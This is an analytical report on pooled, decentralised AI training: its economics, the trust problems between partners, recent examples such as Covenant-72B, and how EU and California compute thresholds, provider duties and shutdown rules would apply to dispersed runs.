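Pool organizers hope to get chips cheaply because many stand idle. Epoch AI thinks a significant share of chips may be idle for long periods but gives no figure. Some of the apparent surplus has not been installed yet. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) counts 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, but estimates that only 12 to 16 million were running.

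According to the same article, the five best-equipped frontier laboratories probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. The rest was also in use, including by smaller developers and by companies that run open models, recommend posts and advertisements, generate images, or work on biology and robotics.

Ownership is more concentrated than use. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Everyone else owned about 6 million H100-equivalents, and the pool of 18,000 workers would need almost 6% of those.

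The payment a pool must offer the owner of an idle chip depends on the cost of electricity and the rent the chip could earn elsewhere. Epoch AI's design for a 10-gigawatt network allows about 2.7 kilowatts per GPU, including cooling and other overheads, which costs 27 cents an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. At Cruz's price, a B200 rents for $6.25 an hour. An owner who can't find a renter gains from any payment above 27 cents, but if the owner can find one, the pool has to offer close to $6.25.

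Epoch AI describes supply in 2026 as tight and says GPU rental prices had risen about 30% by May. Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. That works out to at most $5.70 per H100-equivalent per hour for Colossus 1, about twice the rate that Cruz's price implies.

The deal is also an example of a large company renting out chips it can spare. xAI had enough compute for a frontier run and chose to rent it to a competitor. Its parent company, SpaceX, has since rented capacity to Google too.

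Short gaps are harder to rent out. A company that serves customers during the day may have free chips at night, the situation Google DeepMind simulated in its spare-chip experiment. But frontier laboratories can fill those hours with their own experiments or with rollouts for reinforcement learning, which are easy to interrupt. Other owners can rent out chips at a discount and take them back at short notice. Even at a 90% discount, the largest Cruz mentions, a B200 would earn 63 cents an hour, more than twice its electricity cost.

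A large model also takes a long time to download. For a model of DeepSeek-V3's size, the parameters and Adam's running averages come to 8 terabytes, which take 1.8 hours to download over a 10 Gbps line. A cluster that is free for four hours would spend almost half that time downloading. Keeping an old copy locally wouldn't help much, because the model changes while the cluster is not taking part.

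Spare chips are often old, too. At 16 bits, an A100 has about one-seventh the speed of a B200. A server with eight 80-gigabyte A100s also has too little memory to train Covenant-72B at 16 bytes per parameter, so an owner would need two such servers with a fast link between them.

Spare compute is cheapest when the owner can't find another use for it, and pooled training is one of the more demanding uses. By contrast, a company that wants to run a small model for an hour can start at once on whatever hardware is free.

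### Trusting partners with the model

Companies that pool their chips also have to share the model they are training, and each holds a full copy unless they split it. At 16 bits per parameter, a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 takes up 1.3 terabytes and fits on one inexpensive disk. Any of the ten operators could copy it, and so could an employee or intruder at any of the ten sites. This hardly mattered for Covenant-72B, which Covenant AI intended to publish, but if a company planned to sell access to its model, its main asset would be only as secure as the least secure partner.

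The training data raises similar problems. Each worker has to read its share of the text, which a licence or privacy law may forbid. Partners can keep their data on their own systems and exchange only parameters, as the AI Alliance's Project Tapestry does. This protects the data better than sending it out, but researchers have reconstructed training examples from gradients in small experiments. Updates that combine many steps should reveal much less.

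Splitting the model by layers, as Pluralis does, would keep any one partner from holding all of it. But a group of data-centre operators would then have to send activations over slow links continuously. If each partner held the whole model, they could instead exchange it every half-hour.

Renting avoids most of these problems, because a tenant installs its own software, decides who can log in, and owns the finished model. Companies evidently accept some exposure, since Anthropic's models now run on machines that a rival owns. Members of a pool would have to agree in advance on the design, the data, who may use the result and what happens if someone leaves early. Competing companies would find it hard to agree on any of this, which may be a bigger obstacle than the bandwidth.

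### Pooling by companies and countries so far

There are few real cases of pooled compute, and most involve public bodies or research groups, as in Project Tapestry. Marin has built a scheduler called Iris that lets it use compute anywhere in the world, but its largest run uses 11 racks of the same type.

European governments have taken a simpler approach by jointly funding large computers and sharing them. *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan* (Simpson, 2026) describes how engineers scaled up pretraining for a model with about 1 trillion parameters on such shared infrastructure. Many parties contribute but the chips stay together, so governments get most of what they want from a pool without the slow links. This arrangement is close to the category for which Kryś and colleagues gave no example.

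Chinese companies have a stronger motive than most to pool chips, because US export controls limit how many advanced ones they can buy. Combining older, domestic and imported chips from several sites would let them get more use out of the supply. Chinese researchers have worked on the methods, including SPES and DiLoCoX, the latter from the state-owned telecom operator China Mobile and the start-up 0G Labs.

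But these were research tests, and there is no public sign that a leading Chinese model came from chips pooled between companies. DeepSeek responded to the controls by getting more out of a single cluster of export-version chips. A company with limited chips evidently prefers to improve its own cluster before sharing one. This might change if China's largest developers needed training runs that none of them could complete alone, or if the state directed them to combine their sites.

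### Why the largest owners build large sites

The companies that could most easily train across distant sites have little need for the internet. In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Epoch AI estimates the cost of a dedicated network linking 23 sites in the eastern United States, each near a gas power plant with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity. Together the plants would supply 10 gigawatts, enough to power 3.7 million GPUs and complete a training run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in about 100 days.

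The imagined model has 72 trillion parameters, about a hundred times as many as DeepSeek-V3, and the sites train it with ordinary data parallelism:

1. The run has 2,000 trillion tokens in batches of 1.1 billion, so it takes about 1.8 million updates.
2. To finish in 100 days, the sites have 4.8 seconds for each update.
3. Epoch AI allows another 5%, or about a quarter of a second, for exchanging gradients.
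4. A signal takes 24 milliseconds to cross the 4,800 km network. Sending the gradient takes most of the remaining time and requires 6 million Gbps between neighbouring sites, 30 times the capacity of the MAREA transatlantic cable.

This network is enormous, but it is cheap compared with the buildings and racks it connects. Installing the fibre would cost about $290 million and the switches $120 million. The buildings would cost $90 billion and the racks $150 billion, so the network adds less than 0.2% to the total. Even if Epoch AI has underestimated the network's cost tenfold, it would add less than 2%.

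It may well be an underestimate. Transformer quotes Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis as saying that Microsoft alone had signed fibre deals worth more than $10 billion to connect its data centres. The links probably serve many purposes besides training, but the deals show that a large company can pay for such connections out of its ordinary budget. With so much bandwidth, the company doesn't have to accept the losses that come with infrequent exchanges and compression.

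Epoch AI nevertheless expects companies to prefer single campuses as long as they can get the power. Every added network link can fail, and 23 sites mean 23 sets of permits, builders and local rules. A single campus can also run any training method, including future ones that need constant communication and so wouldn't work across distant sites.

The difficulty of supplying electricity to very large sites is a reason to spread training across several. US grid operators take more than 55 months to process connection requests above 200 megawatts, and utilities hesitate to build for one huge customer that might go bankrupt. A study cited by Epoch AI found that the existing grid has 76 gigawatts of spare capacity for data centres that reduce their use for 22 hours a year. Epoch AI therefore expects companies to build single sites of up to about a gigawatt, and to link sites when they need more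 than 10 gigawatts.

Construction in 2025 and 2026 fits this forecast. Amazon's campus in Indiana held about 500,000 H100-equivalents for Anthropic at the end of 2025, and xAI planned to expand Colossus 2 to 1.4 million. The developer Crusoe designed a 1.8-gigawatt site in Wyoming that could grow to 10 gigawatts. Microsoft has gone furthest in linking large sites and says it wants to train models across several regions.

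OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of total capacity at the end of 2025 and forecasts more than 10 in 2027. If other large companies follow Microsoft, dispersed training could become routine at the frontier while pools remain small.

### Prime Intellect's change of business

Prime Intellect had better reasons than most to continue with pooled training. It originally planned to gather computing power from around the world, develop software to train across it, and let anyone who contributed compute, money or code share ownership of the resulting models. It carried out much of the technical part of that plan with INTELLECT-1 and INTELLECT-2, but then trained INTELLECT-3 in a single cluster.

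By 2026, Prime Intellect's main products were for customers who wanted to train their own models. *Introducing Lab* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning service that spares customers the cost and trouble of running large GPU clusters. The company's website, *Own Your Intelligence*, also offers GPUs on demand, dedicated clusters and a service for running finished models. One example on the site is a training run of about 11 hours on 128 GB200 chips. An announcement by the investor Intel Capital includes plans for "ever-larger compute clusters".

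Some of the original plan survives, since a GPU marketplace also gathers chips from many owners, but it rents them to separate customers for separate jobs. The company's recent software is built for work that divides easily. *Rewriting Prime Agent in Rust* (Thomas, Müller and Karten, 2026) describes how more than 2,000 AI agents rewrote the company's coding tool using over 10,000 isolated environments. Most of those agents could work without waiting for the others, unlike the workers in a pretraining run.

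Prime Intellect knew the costs of both approaches from experience, and it chose to sell access to clusters. That choice carries some weight, but it doesn't settle whether a pool could gather frontier-scale compute. The company may have followed the demand for customised models and could return to pooled training later. Covenant AI, Pluralis and Macrocosmos AI have continued with pooled training.

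### What would overturn the judgement

The clearest evidence against Epoch AI's view would be a much larger run, such as a pool completing one of 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2027. That would be about 20-fold growth in a year, and it would make the trend that has faltered since 2024 look real again. If the pool consisted of ten operators, the run would also show that companies can agree to share a model, whereas a pool of a thousand small members would show that the penalty for using many workers is manageable.

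Measuring that penalty directly could change the estimate sooner. If the penalty stayed at 2 for thousands of workers, a run equivalent to 10²⁶ FLOP in a cluster would need about 5,400 of Covenant AI's workers instead of 18,000. That is still 43,000 B200s, but a government or a group of universities could plausibly assemble them.

A collapse in demand for AI would help pools by leaving many chips idle and making their owners less demanding, but the benefit would be limited because whole clusters would also become cheap to rent. Anyone with a modest budget could then train in one place. Pools would benefit most if chips were plentiful but no single owner would rent out enough of them, for example because governments restricted large rentals or the leading laboratories had reserved every large site.

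The frontier could also slow down. Kaplan's article is part of a debate about slowing it deliberately, in which OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed that laboratories stop at agreed limits until they can monitor their models better. In November 2026, Anthropic postponed its next frontier pretraining run by at least six weeks. A delay that short makes no difference to pools, but a pause of several years would make one if it bound the large laboratories and not the pools, and if researchers kept publishing better methods during it.

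## What dispersed training means for rules based on compute

A pool can fall under AI law with less compute than the leading laboratories use. Several laws apply to models trained with more than a fixed amount of compute, and Covenant-72B, the largest pooled pretraining run, has passed the lowest of these thresholds but remains far below the others. It is less clear who is responsible for a model that dozens of strangers trained together, and whether the authorities would notice a run that doesn't use a large data center.

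### Why laws count operations

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use compute because it combines the size of a model and the amount of training data in one number, which developers can estimate fairly easily. Developers also know this number early, because they have to plan a large run and reserve the chips before it starts. The Commission concedes that compute is an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do.

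According to *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026), researchers who favour such rules also see an advantage in the chips themselves, because authorities can detect computing power, measure it and deny access to it, and only a few companies supply it. The paper presents training on consumer machines as a direct attack on this bottleneck. Large data centres are especially easy to detect, and Transformer compares a multi-gigawatt site to half of Manhattan.

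Dispersed training affects these two advantages differently. A developer can count the operations in a run wherever the chips are, so an honest developer can report a dispersed run as easily as any other. But if a developer doesn't report a run, the authorities have to find it some other way, which is easier when the chips are in one large building.

### The thresholds in force

Under the Commission's guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Its provider, roughly the person or body that puts it on the market, must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

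The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk". Its provider must then also test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* still gives this threshold after the July 2026 amendments. The amendments postponed many rules for high-risk systems but not those for general-purpose models, according to the National Law Review. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

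California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ training operations. That total includes later fine-tuning, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Developers with annual revenues above $500 million have the most demanding duties, which include publishing a safety framework and assessing catastrophic risks. New York and Illinois have also passed frontier-AI laws, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

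| Threshold | Where it applies | Meaning | Covenant-72B, at 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP | EU | general-purpose model (indicative) | 4.8 times the threshold |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | EU | presumed systemic risk | about 1/21 of it |
| 10²⁶ operations | California | frontier model | about 1/210 of it |

Consilience also passed 10²³ FLOP, while INTELLECT-1 and Pluralis-8B stayed below it.

Splitting a training run between many machines doesn't reduce the compute counted under EU rules. When a developer creates a model by merging or averaging parameters, the European Commission counts the compute used to produce everything that was merged. The Commission probably had finished models in mind, but the description also fits DiLoCo. For the systemic-risk threshold, it also counts the compute used to generate training data that isn't public, including data the developer discards. On that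 reading, most rollouts in a pooled reinforcement learning run would count.

Providers' estimates of total training compute are allowed to be off by up to 30%. A well-run pool can stay within that margin, since the two estimates of how much text Covenant-72B processed differ by only about 12%. A provider must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10²⁵ FLOP. An organiser who has fixed the model's size and the amount of text knows in advance whether it will, even without knowing who will join. Teutonic's contest has no such plan, so its organisers couldn't predict the total.

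If pools returned to the fivefold annual growth of late 2024 to early 2026 and made up for the slower growth since, one would pass 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's systemic-risk threshold, in early 2028. At the average pace of the last two years, one would pass it in late 2029. A pool could therefore cross the threshold this decade while remaining well behind the frontier.

The Commission may have changed the threshold by then, as the Act allows. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass it within months, and that experts and EU governments wanted an update but the Commission had not committed to one. Raising the threshold would put pools further below it.

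Better algorithms also weaken fixed thresholds, wherever the chips are. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, so California's threshold misses some very capable models trained by a large company. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, a result that took 10²⁵ FLOP in late 2023 would take about 5 × 10²² three years later. Pools haven't come close to gains of this size, as Covenant-72B needed more than half as much compute as the 2023 model it roughly matches. But the calculation shows why compute becomes a weaker guide to a model's abilities each year. California's legislators anticipated part of the problem and included a finding in the statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, that models behind the frontier may need further legislation later.

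### Linked data centres are still easy to find

A company that trains across several of its own sites poses few new problems for regulators. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, researchers quoted in Transformer, think fears about dispersed training are overstated. Only about a dozen companies own enough data-centre capacity to train a frontier model, even if they combine several locations. Governments can track those companies' chip purchases, and cloud companies already know which customers rent large amounts of compute. The sites would also still be easy to notice. In Epoch AI's imagined 10-gigawatt network, the average site draws more than 400 megawatts, and laying long fibre routes between sites takes visible construction work.

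Legal responsibility doesn't change either, because the same company is the provider in the EU and the developer in California whether it uses one building or 23. Regulators have to count the compute at all its sites together, and its security measures have to cover every site. None of the thresholds above is based only on the size of individual buildings, an approach that would work badly for dispersed training.

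### An open run with 70 contributors

It is less obvious who is responsible for a run like Covenant-72B. At least 70 participants contributed, possibly from many countries, and any of them could leave at any time. The organiser may know some of them only by a blockchain identity.

EU law nevertheless gives a fairly clear answer in this case. A provider is whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under their own name. Under the Commission's guidelines, the provider of a model built by a consortium is usually the coordinator, though it might be the consortium itself. Covenant AI organised the training and published the model, so it is probably the provider. The contributors were paid for computing and released nothing, so their position is much like that of a company that rents out chips. The guidelines aren't binding, however, and the Commission says each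 case needs its own assessment.

The table sets out what each party could do.

| Party | Probable role in EU law | Power to stop the training | Power to withdraw the published model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant AI, the organiser | provider | yes, by no longer merging updates | can stop offering it, but can't delete other people's copies |
| A single contributor | none | no, since another can take its place | none |
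| Cloudflare, which stored the updates | none | could interrupt it | none |
| Bittensor, which paid the workers | none | could end the payments | none |

Covenant AI's current duties are light. Open-source models below the systemic-risk threshold are exempt from most of the documentation, and their foreign providers don't need a representative in the EU. Providers must still have a copyright policy and write a summary of the training data. Covenant AI can write that summary because it chose the text, but Teutonic's organisers would struggle to do so because they let the participants choose it.

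Pluralis plans for many people to own parts of a model that nobody can download. Such a model would not qualify for the exemption, because the European Commission requires public parameters and a licence that lets anyone obtain, use, change and pass on the model. Its organiser would need full documentation once training passed 10²³ FLOP. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, that includes the computing resources and energy used in training. The organiser of a run like Pluralis-8B, which used 330 outside machines, would have to estimate much of this.

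Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the open-source exemption ends and the provider's duties become much harder to perform. The provider has to protect both the model and its physical infrastructure, which here means dozens of sites that the organiser has never seen and can't inspect. The Commission also regards the theft of a model's parameters as a serious incident, but in a DiLoCo-style run every contributor receives all of the parameters as part of the work. If tests near the end of training showed that the model was dangerous, a company training in its own data centres could keep it to itself. The organiser of a dispersed run could decide not to publish it, but contributors would already have copies of a nearly finished version.

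Once published, a pooled model is no harder to withdraw than any other open model. The Commission can order a provider to recall a model from the market, which might end official downloads and commercial use in the EU, but people who have already downloaded it can keep running it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A €15 million fine could exceed everything a small start-up owns, and an organiser that has closed down can't correct a fault in the model.

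The rules would be much harder to apply to a pool with no organiser. Kryś and colleagues describe a network in which the machines coordinate with one another and check one another's work, so that no single party admits members or merges the results. In 2025 they found that no training system had fully achieved this, although some developers were aiming for it. The AI Act's definition of a provider includes an "other body", which might cover the network as a whole, but it isn't clear who would respond to a regulator or pay a fine. A purely volunteer project might also argue that the Act doesn't apply, because a model counts as on the market only if someone supplies it in the course of a commercial activity.

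According to the National Law Review, California defines a frontier developer as any person who "trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model. The organiser of a pooled run clearly initiates the training, but each contributor might also count as having trained the model. Few organisers would have enough revenue to trigger the strictest duties. If ten data-centre operators formed a pool, whether those duties applied could depend on whether the law treated them as affiliates and added up their revenues.

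### How serious the risks are

Kryś and colleagues list four ways dispersed training could weaken rules based on compute. More groups could obtain powerful models, and authorities could lose the ability to shut down a dangerous one. A developer could divide a run between several cloud companies so that none sees its full size, and large runs could become harder to detect. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares dividing a run to splitting bank deposits to stay under a reporting limit. It warns that authorities could become less able to detect frontier runs within a decade if dispersed training keeps growing. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, finds that dispersed training could cross existing legal thresholds, but at a steeply rising cost.

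Pools don't yet do much to spread powerful models. Kryś and colleagues suggest judging pools by their "marginal risk", the danger they add to what is already available. By that standard, Covenant-72B adds very little risk, because anyone can download a far better open model. Brukhman expects companies to stop releasing such models. If they do, the risk would grow, because pools might then produce the best open models.

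The danger of losing the ability to shut a model down is also mostly in the future. Running a large open model for many users currently requires specialised chips, usually in a data centre, where authorities can intervene. Kryś and colleagues point out that a network that could both train and run models, with no central party, would remove that option. They add that supporters of decentralised AI recognise the problem but have no clear solution.

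Heim and Pilz's reassurance depends on how much compute frontier models need, and Epoch AI thinks pools are unlikely to gather that much this decade. This is a good argument against the fear that someone will secretly train a leading model on scattered machines. It is less reassuring about models that are above a fixed legal threshold but short of the frontier. Epoch AI says pools limit what regulation can cover if enforcement relies on training taking place in large data centres.

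Reinforcement learning weakens the argument further. Machines that only generate rollouts don't need a large site or special fibre, so their work leaves fewer visible signs. Transformer noted in 2025 that a shift towards this kind of training could make monitoring harder. But a very large run would still need a sizeable cluster to update the model.

Dispersed training may also have benefits that regulators should weigh. Kryś and colleagues mention that it could make power less concentrated and give developers access to private data without the data having to leave its owner. They take no position on whether decentralising AI development is good overall.

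### Proposed responses

Several proposals focus on chips rather than buildings. Governments could record who buys chips in large numbers, and cloud companies could verify their customers and share information about very large users. Kryś and colleagues support such checks, along with monitoring of workloads and mechanisms built into chips, but say the work is preliminary and too slow.

Records of this kind suit pools like Covenant AI's, because each contributor needed at least eight data-centre chips. They are much less suited to household computers. Registering every gaming card would be expensive and intrusive, and would not show what its owner does with it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites the researcher Mueller, who argues that AI computation is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would require control over all such computing. This objection is persuasive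 for ordinary computers but weaker for specialised chips, as long as only a few companies make them and serious training runs need thousands of them.

Export controls on chips also remain useful, because low-communication methods reduce the traffic between machines but not the amount of arithmetic. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports growing doubts about restrictions on networking equipment, since training now needs only a hundredth of the bandwidth between machines. Kryś and colleagues instead suggest controls on the links inside each machine and on the speed of chip memory, which dispersed training still needs.

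Regulators can impose duties on whoever releases a model without having to find the chips that trained it. The EU already does this, and it works for a pool with a known organiser who wants European users. But these duties mostly take effect late, and they are hard to enforce against an anonymous group that publishes a model and disappears. Lawmakers could partly address this by requiring every large open run to name a responsible organiser before it starts. The Commission can also designate a model as a systemic risk because of its abilities, even if training it took less than 10²⁵ FLOP. That power would matter most if pools became good at training capable models with less compute.

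Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, reports that California's governor ordered state agencies in September 2026 to develop recommendations on kill switches, among other measures. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of the most powerful models to be able to shut them down promptly, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. The operator of linked data centres could comply with such a duty. The organiser of an open pool could comply during training, but not afterwards if the duty covered copies on other people's machines.

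Kryś and colleagues call for more research on making society resilient to the misuse of models that have already spread. They think governments may not need to intervene in pooled training if pools stay well behind the frontier and defences improve enough.
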